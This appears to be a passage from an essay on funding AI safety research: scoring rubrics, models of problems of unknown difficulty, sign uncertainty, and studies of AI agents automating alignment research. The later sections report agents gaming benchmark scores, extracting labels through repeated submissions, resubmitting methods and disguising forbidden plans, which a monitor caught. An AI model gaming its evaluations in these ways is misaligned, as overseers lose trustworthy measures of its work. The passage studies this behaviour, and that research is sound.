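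Averaging has a similar effect. If the threshold is 2.5, a project that three managers score 3, 3 and 3 passes, while one scored 5, 5 and −3 averages 2.3 and fails. That is sensible if the manager who gave the −3 has spotted a real danger. But the scale also stops at 5, so a manager can't say that a project might be a hundred times better than the usual good one. The ARM Fund says it wants to make *hits-based* grants, which will probably fail but could have very large effects. A ceiling of 5 is awkward for such grants because the top of the scale matters most for them.

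The fund also values what funders will learn from a grant. Its managers, then working for the Long-Term Future Fund, were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication. They made the grant partly to find out whether such videos could work, and now consider it one of their better grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and describes its funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". A long investigation makes little sense for a $10,000 grant because it could cost as much as the grant.

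### Whether funders should use a scoring rubric

In June 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money complained that the major AI safety funders judge applications informally. He had previously reviewed grants for homelessness services against a written rubric. A project could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The scores were public, so applicants could see why they had won or lost.

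The AI safety funders that rejected one applicant's group sent him letters without scores or benchmarks. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had published criteria, but he couldn't tell how it had weighed them or whether it had considered them all. He argued that grantmakers who don't have to connect their decisions to written criteria will come to favor whatever feels familiar. Most of the grantmakers had a research background, and he thought this helped explain why research received so much more money than political advocacy.

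Several grantmakers replied to him. One feared that groups would chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if meetings earned points. Another had once suggested comparing grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. A third said that his fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately employed people with different principles.

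The critic answered that funders can add a criterion for the quality of meetings, and that a rough estimate is better than none. He would also let funders overrule the total if they wrote down why.

He had an obvious interest in the matter, and his comparison with housing programmes is weaker than it looks. When a homeless person moves into an apartment, the programme has achieved much of its purpose. A rubric for safety research could score only proxies, and adding more of them doesn't help if they all reward visible activity. But his remedy would take little effort, and it has a benefit that the replies don't address. If funders recorded a score for each criterion, they could look back after some years and see which criteria had identified the projects that other researchers went on to use, which they can't learn from a letter that says the case was not compelling.

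Funders can most easily write criteria when they know what they want. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for new tests of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. Each test had to be relevant to a plausible route to catastrophe, and hard enough that a high score would be clear evidence of serious risk. It also needed *construct validity*, meaning that scores should correspond to real-world performance. Writing equally specific requirements for a new idea about alignment would be much harder, because nobody knows in advance what a good one looks like.

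### Problems of unknown difficulty

Suppose the world has spent $100 million on a problem without solving it, and a funder has another $10 million to spend on it. The failure shows that the problem is not easy, but the next $10 million might still be enough. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed some simple models for this situation.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a problem is completely solved once total spending reaches a threshold *D*, and not solved at all before then. If we have very little idea how hard the problem is, we can treat ln *D* as uniformly distributed between ln *a* and ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest plausible costs. This *log-uniform* distribution makes a cost between $100 million and $1 billion as likely as one between $1 billion and $10 billion, because each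 range covers a factor of ten.

The chance that *D* lies between two amounts *x* and *y* in this range is ln(*y*/*x*) / ln(*b*/*a*). If spending *z* has not solved the problem, we know that *D* is greater than *z*. The chance that an extra amount *d* solves it is therefore the chance that *D* lies between *z* and *z* + *d*, divided by the chance that it lies between *z* and *b*:

*P* = ln((*z* + *d*) / *z*) / ln(*b* / *z*).

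The lower limit *a* cancels out. With *z* = $100 million, *d* = $10 million and *b* = $10 billion, the chance is ln(1.1) / ln(100) = 0.095 / 4.605, or about 2%.

This makes the effect of neglectedness precise. If the world had spent only $10 million so far, the same grant would have a 10% chance of solving the problem. If it had spent $1 billion, the chance would be about 0.4%. The guess about the upper limit matters less. Raising *b* a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, only halves the 2%. This helps because a funder can often find out roughly how much people have spent on a problem but can only guess at the most it might cost.

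To compare two problems, a funder multiplies the chance of solving each one by the value of its solution. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for the expected benefit per dollar. The formula gives a mathematical meaning to *tractability*, which some funders use alongside importance and neglectedness to compare problems.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats all spending as equally useful, though spending $10 million on a bad idea doesn't bring a solution closer. It also assumes that the problem can be solved for at most *b*. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that no amount of money would be enough, the 2% falls to 1%. The model also assigns no value to partial progress, so it fits a mathematical proof better than a set of safeguards that each lower the risk a little.

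A grant's value also depends on what others will spend later. Suppose they will bring the total to $1 billion before dangerous systems arrive, whether or not this funder contributes. The extra $10 million then determines whether the problem is solved in time only if *D* lies between $1 billion and $1.01 billion. Given that $100 million was not enough, the chance of that is ln(1.01) / ln(100), or about 0.2%. The grant is worth a tenth of the value given by the simple calculation, unless solving the problem earlier is valuable in itself.

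### What the reviewers said about MIRI

The model can help a funder choose a problem, but the funder usually needs experts to choose a team. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, whose mathematical work was unlike most AI research. It asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review three of MIRI's papers.

The reviews were mostly unenthusiastic, and several reviewers doubted that the work would do much to make real AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI had made limited progress by its own standards, and compared the output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because MIRI had helped draw attention to the risks of advanced AI long before most people took them seriously.

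The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although its own advisers were still sceptical on balance. The main new evidence was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation, and Open Philanthropy now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, though it did not think this was likely. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over all the others.

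For a hits-based funder, one enthusiastic review can reasonably outweigh many others. Suppose nine reviewers give a project a 0.1% chance of a result worth 10,000 units, and a tenth gives it a 10% chance. A funder who follows the majority will value the project at 10 units, while one who averages the ten probabilities gets about 1.1% and values it at 109 units, 100 of which come from the tenth reviewer's estimate.

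Averaging is the better rule if the enthusiast has noticed something the others missed. In this case the favourable reviewer had also read newer work, so the earlier reviewers may not have been wrong about the papers they saw. But an unusual opinion can also be mistaken, and a funder who keeps asking until someone is enthusiastic will eventually find a reason to fund almost anything. A funder can guard against this by choosing the reviewers in advance and counting every review.

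MIRI later admitted that its 2017 research directions had largely failed, but the reviewers had assessed different work, so this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

### Asking experts to compare grants

In 2022, Nuño Sempere, who studies forecasting and evaluation, tried a more systematic way of using expert judgement. He asked six researchers to compare the nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 by estimating how many times more valuable one grant was than another. This is easier than estimating how much each grant had lowered the chance of catastrophe, because two people can agree that one grant was ten times as good as another without agreeing on the size of the risk.

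The researchers still differed widely. Sempere thought that such a procedure could give a quick first estimate or show where people disagree. For important decisions, he recommended taking more time and modelling how each grant was meant to have its effect. Nobody knows the right answers for these grants, so the experiment could test whether the researchers agreed but not whether any were right.

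When experts differ by large factors, the way a funder combines their estimates can determine the result. Suppose three judges think that grant A was 0.1, 1 and 100 times as valuable as grant B. The average is about 34, which favors A. But the same estimates make B 10, 1 and 0.01 times as valuable as A, and the average of those is about 3.7, which favors B. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, avoids this contradiction. It makes A about 2.2 times as valuable as B whichever grant is the baseline. But it also gives much less weight to the judge who said 100, who may have foreseen a rare success, so asking that judge for reasons would help the funder more than refining the average.

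### When the effect could be good or bad

All these methods help a funder estimate how much good a project might do. Funders also face *sign uncertainty*, or doubt about whether the project's total effect will be good or bad.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could be reasonable to put the odds of doing good at 60/40 for work with a narrow aim. For effects on the scale that draws most people to AI safety, he thought the odds were worse than 51/49. He also thought that people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. He was still excited to work in the field, but accepted that his overall effect might turn out to be negative.

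Safety work can do harm by speeding up AI progress. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so the developer can earn more from it and afford to build the next model sooner. The ARM Fund tries to screen out projects that could speed up progress significantly, because that would leave less time to prepare. It is also wary of work that companies could easily use to make dangerous AI look safe.

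A project can do harm by making a system safer. Suppose a developer holds back a system because it has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safety project then lowers the chance to 4%, and the developer releases the system. People now face a 4% risk from it instead of none. If the developer would have released the system at 8%, the same project halves the risk. When nobody knows what the developer would have done, the project lowers the expected risk only if the developer was more likely than not to release the system anyway.

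Wei Dai, an independent researcher, made a general argument of this kind in 2025. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An *illegible* problem is one they overlook or don't understand, so they may allow deployment anyway. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to reduce existential risk, or may even do harm. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

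The argument depends on leaders waiting, and there is some evidence that they don't. Anthropic described test recognition as a problem in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the model, and later released others with the same problem. Its leaders may have judged that these models were not capable enough for the problem to be dangerous, so this is weak evidence about how a company would behave when the stakes were higher. But competition will push companies to release models then too. If they are going to deploy models with known problems, solving those problems lowers the risk.

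Dai's argument is more troubling for funders than for companies, because a problem that is illegible to policymakers is often illegible to funders too. AISI asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators, but people in industry and government mostly ask for help with problems they have already noticed. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which had about $40 million to spend, covered 21 research areas and acknowledged a bias toward those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although it recognised that both might be needed. The high bar is understandable because poor work is hard to detect in these areas, but it means less money goes to the problems that Dai thinks matter most.

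### Whether positive expected value is enough

A common reply to sign uncertainty is that a project only has to do good on average. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is 510 − 490 = 20 units. If the alternative is a safe project worth 5 units, the risky one is the better choice despite its 49% chance of doing harm. Shah gave Ngo much the same answer when he pointed out that nearly any action can backfire.

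The reply is correct, but with odds this close, a small error reverses the answer. If the true chance of doing good is 49%, the expected value is −20. Applicants and funders both want to believe that their work helps, so an estimate of 51% should worry them more than one of 80%, which could be somewhat too high without changing the answer.

A harmful project is more likely to be funded when there are many funders to apply to. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If their mistakes are independent and the applicants try all five, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving welcomes applications for small projects that other funders have rejected. That helps good projects that one funder has misjudged, but a funder who receives such an application should ask why the others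 refused.

When a project is about as likely to do harm as good, finding out which it would do can be worth far more than starting it. If a funder could find out for certain whether the project above would do good, and funded it only if it would, the expected value would rise from 20 units to 510. No investigation will give certainty, but a funder considering the lie detector could ask developers, before making the grant, whether they would drop another safeguard once they had the detector.

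## Judging safety research done by AI systems

People did most of the work in the projects discussed so far, but companies now also give research to *AI agents*, models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, running experiments and reading the results. An agent can try more methods in two days than most teams try in six months, so the choice of proxy task matters more.

Suppose one in a hundred methods scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test. A team that tries five methods has a 5% chance of finding at least one of these. A group of agents that tries 150 has a 78% chance, and it will build on whatever scored well. Goodhart's law applies to human researchers too, but they usually reach the flaw more slowly and have more time to notice that something is odd.

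Much safety research has no score for an agent to optimise. When someone asks an agent whether a North Star is worth pursuing, for example, the person who reads its answer may not be able to tell whether it is good.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can check it. In *number-go-up* research, they can measure whether the work succeeded. In *normal science*, they check claims by experiment but need judgement to interpret the results. In *conceptual* research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it".

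Safety research includes all of these kinds of research. Lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders was a case of making a number go up. The study of shutdown resistance was normal science because its explanation led to a prediction that could have proved false. Soares's claim that AI systems' abilities will outrun their good behaviour is conceptual for now, as is much of any theory of change.

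Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He thinks their record in conceptual fields is much weaker, but he wants to automate conceptual alignment research too.

One commenter objected that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. Another described asking a language model what a paper was missing. If the model finds a gap, the researcher can usually confirm it, but if it reports that the paper looks good, the researcher has learnt very little. Some parts of a project are therefore easier to check than others. Anyone can rerun an agent's experiment, but people can still disagree about whether the result matters for future models.

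*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how safety research done by AI agents could go wrong even if no AI system sabotages it. The agents' work, and the safety assessment based on it, could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model, whereas they would know if the agents had found no solution.

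### A high score that did not travel

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which tested nine Claude agents on a problem with a clear score. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap a method closes between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

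Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on maths and coding data. One worked on both, and the other worked on maths but failed on code. They also tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they didn't get the best out of the larger model, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents started with.

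The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. In the maths data, the most common answer to a question was often right, so an agent could ignore the weak model. In the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, which let them extract correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

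### Ten failures with several tests each

Wen and colleagues recommended giving agents several datasets and testing their ideas on entirely new ones. Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did much of this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy and some other safety failures by fine-tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further and set agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and power-seeking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training.

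Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the percentage of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't score well with a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks.

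The agents never saw the test questions. Another Claude model read each method's code before training to check that it used no benchmark data and did not copy a stronger model's answers. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each failure. The winning methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest result, and 96% for reward hacking, the highest. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

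The researchers used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so *Petri* is a cleaner test. In this auditing tool, one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The chosen methods improved on the original model's scores for almost every failure. For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the ranking.

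| | Original model | Bottom of the ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception had a slightly positive benchmark score, but it made the model worse than no training did. In the top half of the ranking, higher scores came with little improvement that the audit could detect. Raising benchmark scores further may have stopped helping, or the small models may have been close to their limit. Four methods per failure are too few to tell.

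The researchers also tried giving agents only one benchmark. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and proposed a total of 1,188 methods. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change was close to zero on the benchmarks their teams had not seen. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check for this closed 29%, so anyone using that benchmark without the check would have chosen the wrong methods.

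The main study's check on general abilities was loose enough to miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. In a later version, Chen and colleagues retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and they now claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities.

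A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts was reported as a result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also tried a setup closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was optimising for the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

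### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%.

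The researchers do not call this a direct comparison of people and agents, because the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. An agent whose idea fell short in this way could change its method and try again.

The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the people had about four. If both had ideas of the same quality, with scores that varied independently on a bell curve, the best of four would on average be about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents' best score would usually be well above the people's even though their ideas were no better, and if the scores were noisy, part of that lead would be luck.

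A company that wants a fix may not care whether it came from insight or from 150 attempts, especially as an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour. The agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from a human idea as in thirty that didn't. They apparently didn't need people to suggest a method, but people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the models.

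### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two questions that had no score to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran most of Anthropic's August experiments. Each question came from an unpublished paper, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of tabular data a model receives. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading AI conference.

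The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers gave these papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The reviewer of the persona paper objected that the agent picked its main traits by hand, used a possibly circular measure, and hardly justified its small training set. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

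Both agents started with reasonable ideas but gave them up too easily. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which read their drafts over many rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Researchers would have to give the AI reviewer some good papers too to find out whether AI systems can already judge research they can't yet do.

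Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. Their problem was poor judgement about which experiments to run and when to start again.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the team that ran it were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. A second run on the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same weaknesses, although it used up its budget in just over two days. These limitations are good reasons not to generalise far, but the two papers were still weak, and they also exceeded the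 conference's page limit.

The kind of feedback the agents received probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's study. Anthropic's agents working on jailbreaks could see that one type of training scored better than another, and they switched to it. An agent whose paper has been rejected knows that the paper is weak, but it has no ranking to show which other project would be stronger, so it has to judge that for itself, as a good researcher does.

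### Training one model to explain another

Researchers can also try to create a score for work that lacks one. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, proposed this for interpretability in December 2025, in reply to Google DeepMind's team, which favoured a pragmatic approach, and Leo Gao, who favoured an ambitious one. Steinhardt thought DeepMind's team was right to test its work against measurable behaviour, but paid too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. He thought Gao's approach took this structure seriously, but was very indirect and perhaps impossible. He suggested training an AI assistant to understand the model and then having it pass on what it learnt.

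The assistant needs a task that it can do well only by learning something important about the model's internals. For example, it could predict how the model will behave after researchers change some of its activations, or find which neurons to remove to switch off a behaviour. Researchers can check each answer by running the model, so they can produce a lot of training data without human labels.

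Steinhardt and his colleagues had built an example, which they called a *predictive concept decoder*. Its encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and its decoder has to predict the model's behaviour from this list alone. After training the system on ordinary web text, the researchers fine-tune it to answer questions about the model. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on. This partly meets the critic's complaint that nobody can trace such tools' descriptions back to the activations.

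A good score shows that the list contains information that helps the decoder predict the model, but the concepts may not mean what people think they mean. The encoder and decoder might use a code that produces accurate predictions but misleads people who read it. Average accuracy also reveals little about rare behaviour. If a model deceives people in one answer out of 10,000, an assistant that always predicts honesty will be right 99.99% of the time.

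Developers would most like to ask such an assistant whether a model has a hidden goal, but they don't know the right answer for any real model. They could train and test the assistant on model organisms, though these may not resemble real models. Without such checks, they have the same problem as the owners in ARC's diamond example, who can't tell an honest reporter from one that tells them what they expect to hear.

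Steinhardt also suggested rewarding the assistant for how well people do on a task when they have its answers, which would test more directly whether its explanations are useful. To save effort, he would replace the person with another language model, but an explanation that helps a language model may not help a human reader.

### Choosing what to score

Nobody asked the agents in these experiments to choose a North Star or a theory of change. Chen and colleagues picked failures that researchers had already studied widely, and they inspected examples from each benchmark by hand before using it. They acknowledge that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback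 is easier to get. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith likewise thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

Automation could therefore worsen the problem Wei Dai described. Company leaders can already see the failures that have good benchmarks, and agents could fix these quickly while less visible problems remained. Wen and colleagues hope instead that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. A funder could check which is happening by tracking what researchers work on after agents take over their scored tasks.

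People could also test how well agents choose proxy tasks by adapting the single-benchmark experiments. Before each run, agents and human researchers would predict which benchmark will lead to fixes that work on the others, and afterwards they would compare their predictions with the results. Chen and colleagues found such results hard to predict, so the test would be demanding.

A choice of North Star would take longer to check, because the models it concerns don't exist yet. An agent could list a theory of change's assumptions and point to the weakest, but people would still have to check any assumption about what developers will do.
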